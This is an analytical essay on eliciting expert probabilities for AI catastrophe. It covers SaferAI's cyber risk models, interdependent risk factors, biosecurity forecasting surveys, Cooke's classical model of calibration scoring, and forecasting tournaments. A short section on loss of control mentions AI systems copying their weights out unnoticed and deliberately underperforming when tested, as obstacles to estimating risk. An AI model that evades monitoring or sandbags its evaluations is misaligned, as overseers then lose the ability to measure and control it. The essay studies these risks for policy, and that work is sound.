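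Knol and colleagues write that when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence, formal elicitation is one of the few ways to bring together what scientists know. That is a reason not to set the bar too high. It is a good argument for asking experts who know something about the question, but not for asking those who don't, because urgency doesn't make them better informed.

Guidance could therefore tell organisers not to publish a single probability if the experts can't support it with cases, data or a tested model, or if rewording the question changes the answers by orders of magnitude. It could also tell them not to ask when no decision depends on the result. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. A regulator could likewise have an accurate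 figure for AI catastrophe by 2050 and still not know whether to spend money on preventing biological attacks or cyberattacks.

Organisers who decide against asking for a single probability can still ask for a less precise answer. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from EFSA, allows experts to give probability bounds, such as "between 0.1% and 20%". Experts should also be free to decline. In an elicitation on two flame retardants, described in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, the experts missed having an "I don't know" option, which they considered importantly different from "very low confidence".

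A rating can also mean little if the scale doesn't fit the question. One of the Delphi study's 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for such harm, so the organisers told the experts to adapt the human rights category. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a view of the risk, but the ratings still produced a probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues sensibly left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to rely on the estimate.

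On the evidence so far, premise 3 fails for a precise probability of human extinction from AI. Experts might still defend an upper or lower limit. They also have more evidence about smaller disasters, especially cyberattacks, where Lohn notes that intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. For extinction, a sensible default would be to report the bounds experts will defend, their reasons, and how many declined to answer, instead of a single figure.

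## Breaking AI risk into questions experts can answer

Experts who can't justify a probability of catastrophe may still know a lot about the steps that would lead to it. A security specialist may have no useful view on human extinction but have watched many intruders try to get into company networks. The main reply to the doubts about premise 3 is to ask experts about the parts of a risk and calculate the whole from their answers. The NRC's pipe panel did this when it estimated how often each set of pipes would fail and let analysts add up the frequencies.

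### From a scenario to an expected loss

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a detailed version of this approach for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to reach its end, and how much harm it then does.

Analysts start by choosing scenarios that each combine an actor, a target and a type of attack. For example, a criminal group might break into a small company's network and demand a ransom. In cybersecurity, standard lists of actors, targets and attacks gave 560 possible combinations. The analysts keep combinations that have been common or that AI seems likely to affect, and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites.

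The analysts then split each scenario into factors. For deliberate misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The success probability is usually the most complicated, so the analysts divide it into steps. They multiply the probabilities if an attacker must complete every step. If either of two routes is enough, they work out the chance that both fail and subtract it from 1. For two independent routes that work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

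Narrow questions are easier to answer and easier to match with a test of an AI model, but splitting a question can lose information. An expert who estimates whether a state-backed group will get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If analysts split that question into specific routes, the answer leaves out any route they forgot.

The analysts next estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no AI or got no real help from it. They use past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist reviews the result. SaferAI tested one such review by altering three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before the reviewer saw them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

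Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model. To estimate it, the analysts use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing what AI can do. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI are more informative, but they cost far more and apply only to the models tested. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each one, they ask experts a question such as how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to a model and this is the hardest task the model can reliably solve. The answers give a rough curve from benchmark score to risk, so the analysts can place a new model on the curve without reconvening the experts.

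Finally, a computer combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a distribution of the expected yearly loss that weights every expert equally.

### Fifty judgments from each of nine experts

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the organisers used AI models to play the part of experts.

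The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. The organisers describe the nine as a convenience sample, meaning they took the people they could get and didn't select a panel to cover the range of views in the field. Nobody knows whether the other 34 would have answered differently.

The study followed the IDEA protocol. Experts gave private estimates in two rounds, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between, and explained their numbers in writing. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. For example, an expert might put the chance of getting into a network at 30%, with a plausible range of 15% to 50% and 80% confidence in that range. Letting experts choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

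The ransomware model had ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. That made 50 estimates per expert, or 200 numbers in each round, plus their reasons. According to Murray and colleagues, one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. To limit the load, the organisers didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

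Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI, and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third as high. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of capability. Either answer could be sincere, but a facilitator should ask about it before it is multiplied by nine other numbers.

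The organisers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if disagreement made them less certain. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. It measures how the experts responded to disagreement, not their calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no fixed limit.

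The panel expected the yearly loss from this kind of ransomware to rise as AI models solve harder tasks. But the mean of the combined distribution lay above the middle half of the results because a minority of very high values pulled it up, much as a few extreme judgments did in the earthquake studies of the 1980s.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The estimated loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues trace the fall partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so cut off some of its highest values. That part of the fall is a side effect of the method and is not evidence about attackers. In all nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher for a future AI model that could solve every benchmark task than for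 the 2025 models.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and publishes them mainly so that specialists can see where they disagree. That is the right use for them, since eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts and the ninth on a small group of volunteers.

### What happens when the factors move together

An invented example shows how much the arithmetic depends on the links between factors. Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million. Now suppose that AI could triple the number of attempts, raise the success rate to 8%, and triple the cost of each success to $1.5 million, and that experts give each change a 50% chance.

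If the changes are independent, analysts can multiply the averages to get an expected loss of $100 million (2,000 × 0.05 × $1 million). But the same AI skills might bring about all three changes. If AI helps attackers with all three or none, the loss is either $360 million or $10 million, and the average is $185 million.

Links between factors can also lower the estimate. Companies that face more attacks might improve their defences, so either the number of attempts or the success rate rises, but never both. Attacks would then succeed 60 times a year in one case and 80 times in the other. At an average cost of $1 million per successful attack, the expected loss would be $70 million.

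| How the three changes are related (invented numbers) | Expected yearly loss | Chance that all three happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $100 million | 12.5% |
| All happen or none does | $185 million | 50% |
| Either attempts or the success rate rises, never both | $70 million | 0% |

The experts gave each change the same 50% chance in every row. A panel could therefore judge every factor correctly and still be badly wrong about the total, especially the worst case.

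SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did, and all their estimates refer to a stated level of AI capability. But the models don't link the success rate to the number of attackers, although an attack that works more often would probably attract more criminals.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the number of possible links between factors grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45. Asking about every pair at every level of capability would add 225 questions to the 50 that each ransomware expert already answered. A more practical rule would be to ask experts which few links matter most and show the result with and without them.

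### Asking how a capability or a safeguard changes the risk

A panel can avoid much of this arithmetic by estimating the whole risk several times under different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used this design to survey 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

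Participants estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached a certain capability, and in some cases that governments and companies had also adopted certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
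| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

These answers are more useful to a regulator than a bare probability of catastrophe. They suggest that the two safeguards together would remove about two-thirds of the risk in the influenza scenario. The design also takes far less of each expert's time than estimating a full chain of steps would. But each expert reasons privately from the assumption to the epidemic, so if two experts disagree, the numbers don't show whether they differ about how many people would attempt an attack or how far a virus would spread.

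The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may also reflect more than the effect of the capability itself. An expert who is told that AI will pass the virology test by early 2026 may conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than expected, and raise the estimate for that reason too. Organisers should ask experts whether they mean the effect of this one capability or the risk in a world where it exists.

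The virology assumption soon came true. The institute and the research organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the experts still stood by their answers, their estimate for 2028 should have risen towards 1.5%.

A later survey by the institute gives some reason to doubt that it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 77 superforecasters and experts gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The earlier group may have contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own earlier answer, but it suggests that what people say they would believe in a hypothetical case may not predict what they believe when the case becomes real. Organisers could test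 this by asking the same experts again once an assumption has come true.

The two designs can also work together. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. The model has six factors, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, and how many deaths an epidemic might cause. Righetti estimates that about 1% of 20 million science and engineering graduates, or 200,000 people, could make a virus in a laboratory. If AI raised the share to 11%, 2.2 million could.

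Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI also helped attackers plan. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. Much of this uncertainty affects both figures, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack with or without AI. Experts may therefore know the size of the increase better than they know either probability.

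Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the analysis gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The risk rises roughly four- to sevenfold in both this analysis and the institute's survey. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute helped run Righetti's survey and the reviewers may have anchored on the numbers they were reviewing.

### Scenarios that nobody modelled

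A calculation covers only the scenarios someone chose to include. SaferAI's cyber study covered nine, and Righetti left out attacks by states. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. Four of them, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so this criticism comes partly from the method's own developers.

A lower bound is more useful for justifying safeguards than for justifying a release. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the modelled scenarios already add up to $1.5 billion, the company has exceeded the limit regardless of what the analysts left out. If they add up to $500 million, the regulator can't tell whether the company is within the limit, because the missing scenarios might account for another $500 million or more.

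The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. The cyber models assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate. A report that presents the total as a minimum should therefore list the assumptions that raise it as well as the missing scenarios.

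Rare, very expensive attacks cause a similar problem within a scenario. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack would say $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

### More detail without more evidence

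A long chain of estimates can be less accurate than a single guess, even if it looks more scientific. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 20%, the product is about six times the true value. A bias shared by the whole panel compounds in this way, whereas errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worthwhile when data are sparse, and warned that the extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

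One remedy is to build several simple models with different structures and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the total loss but both show that better network monitoring would prevent more damage than staff training. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which estimate was right. A regulator that wants to enforce a limit on the total loss would need stronger evidence.

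Benchmark scores don't directly measure real harm, and better arithmetic can't close that gap. The cyber study used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or fix. Neither measures how well AI can trick an employee into revealing a password, so estimates for steps like that had to be extrapolated from other skills. The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply with progress on BountyBench than on Cybench. The choice of benchmark may therefore affect the result, although the BountyBench tasks may simply have covered a wider range of difficulty.

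A panel that saw only results from tasks done at a computer could easily have overestimated how much AI models from mid-2025 helped novices in a biology laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI enabled people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on computer tasks. But in a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 5.2% of novices with access to mid-2025 models completed three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

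The risk of an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs the intent to cause an outbreak and a virus that spreads.

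Asking experts about parts of a risk lets researchers check some of the answers. SaferAI wants to record its predictions before trials like Active Site's and compare them with the results. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks that both steal and encrypt data once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security firms to see, but it would be hard to attribute to a particular AI model, since new models and new attack methods appear at the same time. Still, the prediction could be shown wrong within a few years, unlike a probability of extinction by 2100.

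### Loss of control has no agreed chain of steps

The approach is hardest to apply when the AI system itself is the source of the danger, for example if it pursues goals its operators didn't intend and they can't stop it. Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to such cases, because these also involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

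The risk of losing control of AI also has no useful baseline. Criminals attacked companies before they had AI, so experts can estimate how much AI adds to that risk. But the risk of losing control of AI is zero without AI, so experts cannot estimate it as a multiple of an earlier risk. They would have to estimate its absolute level, with no past cases to start from.

Cyber experts can divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics observed in real attacks. Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for loss of control. One expert might imagine an AI system that secretly copies itself to outside computers, and another a system that gradually gains authority as companies come to depend on it. If the first expert estimates a 10% chance that the system avoids detection and the second estimates 60%, the average of 35% describes neither scenario.

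A system that could undermine human oversight might also recognise when it is being tested and deliberately perform badly. Its scores on several benchmarks would then all be too low, and so would every estimate based on them.

Experts can still answer narrower questions about a specified system. For example, a company could ask how likely its monitoring is to catch a model trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of a particular data centre. Tests could supply evidence, and the answer could support one part of a safety case. But a low probability for one step limits the total risk only if every route to disaster includes that step. A 5% limit on the chance that a model copies itself unnoticed doesn't limit the risk from a model that could cause a disaster without leaving the data centre.

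Premise 3 is therefore strongest for familiar kinds of cyberattack, where experts have past incidents to draw on, and weaker for biological attacks, where they have laboratory trials but few real cases. For loss of control, guidance could allow panels to estimate the probability of specific steps in specific systems, but advise against multiplying those estimates into an overall probability until specialists agree on which steps are necessary.

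## Testing experts when few answers are known

Experts can answer narrower questions, but a regulator still needs to know whether to trust the answers. Premise 4 is that organisers can check this. They can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right, so they test the experts on seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers the organisers can verify. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to turn the results into weights for each expert's judgments, which became known as the classical model.

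### How the classical model scores an expert

Experts answer the seed questions in the same form as the real ones, usually as a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in each outer interval and 45% in each inner one. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with the following results.

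| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Observed count | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 2 | 20% |
| 5th percentile to median | 45% | 3 | 30% |
| Median to 95th percentile | 45% | 3 | 30% |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 2 | 20% |

The expert's 90% ranges contained only six of the ten true values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

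To calculate the score, analysts first measure the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p* using relative entropy, the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. Here that is 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), or about 0.311. They multiply this by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions, and get 6.2. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chance of a value of 6.2 or more is then about 0.10, so the expert scores 0.10 and passes a cutoff of 0.05.

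Now suppose the expert answers twenty questions and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The proportions haven't changed, but 2*N* has doubled, so the result is 12.4, the score drops to about 0.006, and the expert fails. The expert's judgment is no worse, but twenty questions give stronger evidence of overconfidence than ten do. If a rule set a cutoff but not the number of seed questions, a company could therefore satisfy it easily by asking fewer questions.

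Experts could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also has an information score. For each question, analysts take the smallest range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10%. They then measure how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range. The formula is again a relative entropy, the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the range that each interval takes up. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, and one who gives 35, 40 and 45 scores 1.76. (For quantities that could span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale.)

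An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, or zero if their calibration score is below the cutoff. In this invented panel, each expert has answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 72% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 28% |
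| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.50 | 0.00001 | 0 |

Even without a cutoff, Expert C would have almost no influence despite giving the narrowest ranges, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In 33 real studies, the best calibration score on a panel was typically about 890,000 times the worst.

Analysts usually try the possible cutoffs, rather than fixing one at 0.05, and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Choosing the cutoff this way also gives experts a reason to be honest, since over a long run of questions they get the most weight by stating what they believe.

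### Does performance weighting beat a plain average?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) is the source of the figures from the 33 studies. The studies date from 2006 to March 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 32 of them. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting.

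For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. The combined score for performance weighting was typically 1.44 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

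All of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within one panel. The combined score stays the same if the information doubles and the calibration score halves, but a safety regulator might disagree with that trade-off, because a range that misses the truth may be much worse for deciding on safeguards than one that is too wide.

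The dispute over these tests goes back to 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the classical model predicts well on questions other than its own seed questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting when they extended the test to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

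Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and illustrated this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so they fit the full record equally well and get equal weight. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. Their combined probability for tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Likewise, removing a head lowers the combined probability for heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast looks about a hundred times worse than the even odds that the full record supports.

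Cooke invented the method and so has a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic is right. It shows that the bias exists, but the example was built to make the bias large and doesn't show how much it affected Clemen's 14 studies. Colson and Cooke's test leaves out several questions at once, which should reduce the bias. Neither side has tested performance weighting on the questions that organisers wanted answered, because those answers rarely become known.

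Performance weighting also depends on having a good expert in the group. It did best in studies where the top expert was well calibrated, and the number of experts or seed questions made no detectable difference. In 7 of the 33 studies, even the best expert failed the calibration test at the 0.05 level. In one, the San Diego study, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting however Colson and Cooke divided the questions. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, and Hanea and colleagues note that it often performs quite well against more sophisticated methods. They advise against weighting experts by anything other than past performance, such as citations or self-ratings.

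The evidence is clearer against averaging experts' percentiles, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a capability will arrive in one to three years, and another is 90% sure that it will take seven to nine. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives four to six years, a period that both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities open. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaged percentiles were overconfident enough to fail at the 0.05 level. Companies that follow METR's template for the EU Code would report forecasts as percentiles, so the AI Office should avoid combining those forecasts by averaging the percentiles.

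### What could serve as seed questions for AI

A good seed question resembles the real question closely enough that doing well on one predicts doing well on the other. Hanea and colleagues recommend that seed questions use the same answer format and require the same kind of reasoning as the real question, and that some come from each subfield the panel must cover. The best sources of seed questions are experiments whose results are due soon after the elicitation. Little research exists on what else makes a seed question good.

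Benchmark results are the easiest answers to find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some background in AI, but the organisers recruited participants mainly through social media and a newsletter, so they weren't a panel of leading experts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
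|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

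The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on effects outside the laboratory. The benchmark they misjudged most was Cybench, which SaferAI used to estimate the risk of ransomware. Some of them had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, and it can be very misleading if they aren't. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert forecasts ten benchmarks so closely linked that all ten true values fall in the same interval. The expert scores only about 0.001 if that is one of the two middle intervals, and practically zero if it is an outer one. Real benchmarks aren't linked that tightly, but one unexpectedly good year for AI could still make every cautious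 expert look incompetent. A panel would do better with two or three benchmarks that test different skills, plus questions about adoption, incidents and experiments, than with ten coding tests.

Small details can spoil a benchmark question as well. OpenAI's o3 raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, but the organisers did not update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum. Organisers would have to settle the starting figure, the scoring method and the closing date before anyone answered.

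The date when AI reaches a capability seems a better match for the forecasts that the EU Code requires, but dates are hard to score. Suppose a well-calibrated expert gives each of ten capabilities a median arrival time of two years. After one year, perhaps three have arrived, all earlier than the median. An organiser who scored only those three would wrongly conclude that the expert underestimates the pace of progress, because the capabilities that take longer haven't arrived yet. Asking whether each capability will exist by a fixed date avoids this bias.

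Those answers are probabilities for yes-or-no questions, which forecasting tournaments often grade with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Cooke objects that someone who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 gets the same total score whether a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time. The objection is sound if the aim is to test calibration alone, but weaker if the aim is to compare forecasters on the same questions, because a rival who had noticed the coin's bias would score much better.

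Developers' own risk classifications are appealing seed questions because they are close to what regulators care about, but the developer decides the outcome and can change the question, and an insider might know the decision in advance. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for four kinds of danger. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three levels went up. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so that question had no answer.

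Some forecasting questions use a person's opinion as the outcome. One in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This question has a clear answer, but it tests whether forecasters can predict what Bostrom will say.

Counts of incidents are closer to actual harm. But Jackson and colleagues warn that incidents are reported selectively, that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that public lists of software vulnerabilities generally don't record whether AI was involved. Asking experts how many AI-assisted intrusions will happen next year has no usable answer, but asking how many a particular database will list for that year, as of 1 March, does. An expert could still get the database's count wrong by misjudging how many victims come forward.

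Uplift trials are the closest match for questions about misuse. Before a trial's results are published, each expert could give percentiles for the share of novices who will succeed with and without AI. However, organisers would have few trials to choose from, and different tests of the same subject can support opposite conclusions. An expert who expected rapid progress in biology would have done well on the computer-based virology test and badly on Active Site's laboratory trial. The laboratory result should count for more if the panel's real question is about making a virus.

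### How specialists and superforecasters have done

The largest test of long-range risk forecasters so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

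By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
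| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. All four outcomes reflect the same fast progress in language models. Treated as a single result, they favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that to about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent.

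The climate questions also suggest caution. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists were also less accurate than superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them look better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. They may simply be more optimistic about their own fields.

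Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated laypeople. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual and somewhat more accurate than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Any panel on AI should therefore treat a plain trend line as one more expert. If the specialists can't beat it on the seed questions, they haven't shown that their judgment adds anything.

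Colson and Cooke point out that choosing superforecasters is a form of performance weighting, because the tournament that first identified them in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. The tournament's seed questions were about current affairs. People selected this way had no advantage in forecasting AI benchmarks, which fits Hanea and colleagues' advice that seed questions should resemble the real ones.

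The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so an organiser who knew which expert to trust would still face a lot of uncertainty.

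Few of the panel's questions have answers yet, and no one seems to have published an accuracy score for the panel as a whole. In the early results, AI has moved faster than the experts expected. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey in which the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

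The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

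A forecast about mathematics was also overtaken early. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would give the first year a chance of only about 4%. But the experts weren't asked for a year, so we don't know how likely they thought such an early solution was.

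People notice surprising results like these more than forecasts that come true on schedule, but the results are still a reason to doubt that specialists and superforecasters differ much on AI today. In 2022 the specialists expected faster progress. By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters had caught up, and on one question they expected faster progress than the specialists did. They forecast that AI would reliably complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the specialists forecast 2030. A weight based on the 2022 results would favour specialists for a difference in outlook that may have disappeared.

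### From next year's benchmarks to rare disasters

A regulator wants to know whether people who forecast benchmarks well can also be trusted on harms that are rare or decades away. The tournament's organisers looked for a link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected it later.

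This shows that performance weighting wouldn't settle the argument about catastrophe. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same mix of views on a risk, giving more weight to the accurate ones hardly changes the panel's answer. Specialists and superforecasters in the tournament differed about eightfold on the chance of human extinction from AI, and their short-term records give little reason to prefer either side. Short-term skill may still carry over to long-term forecasts, but nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates were right.

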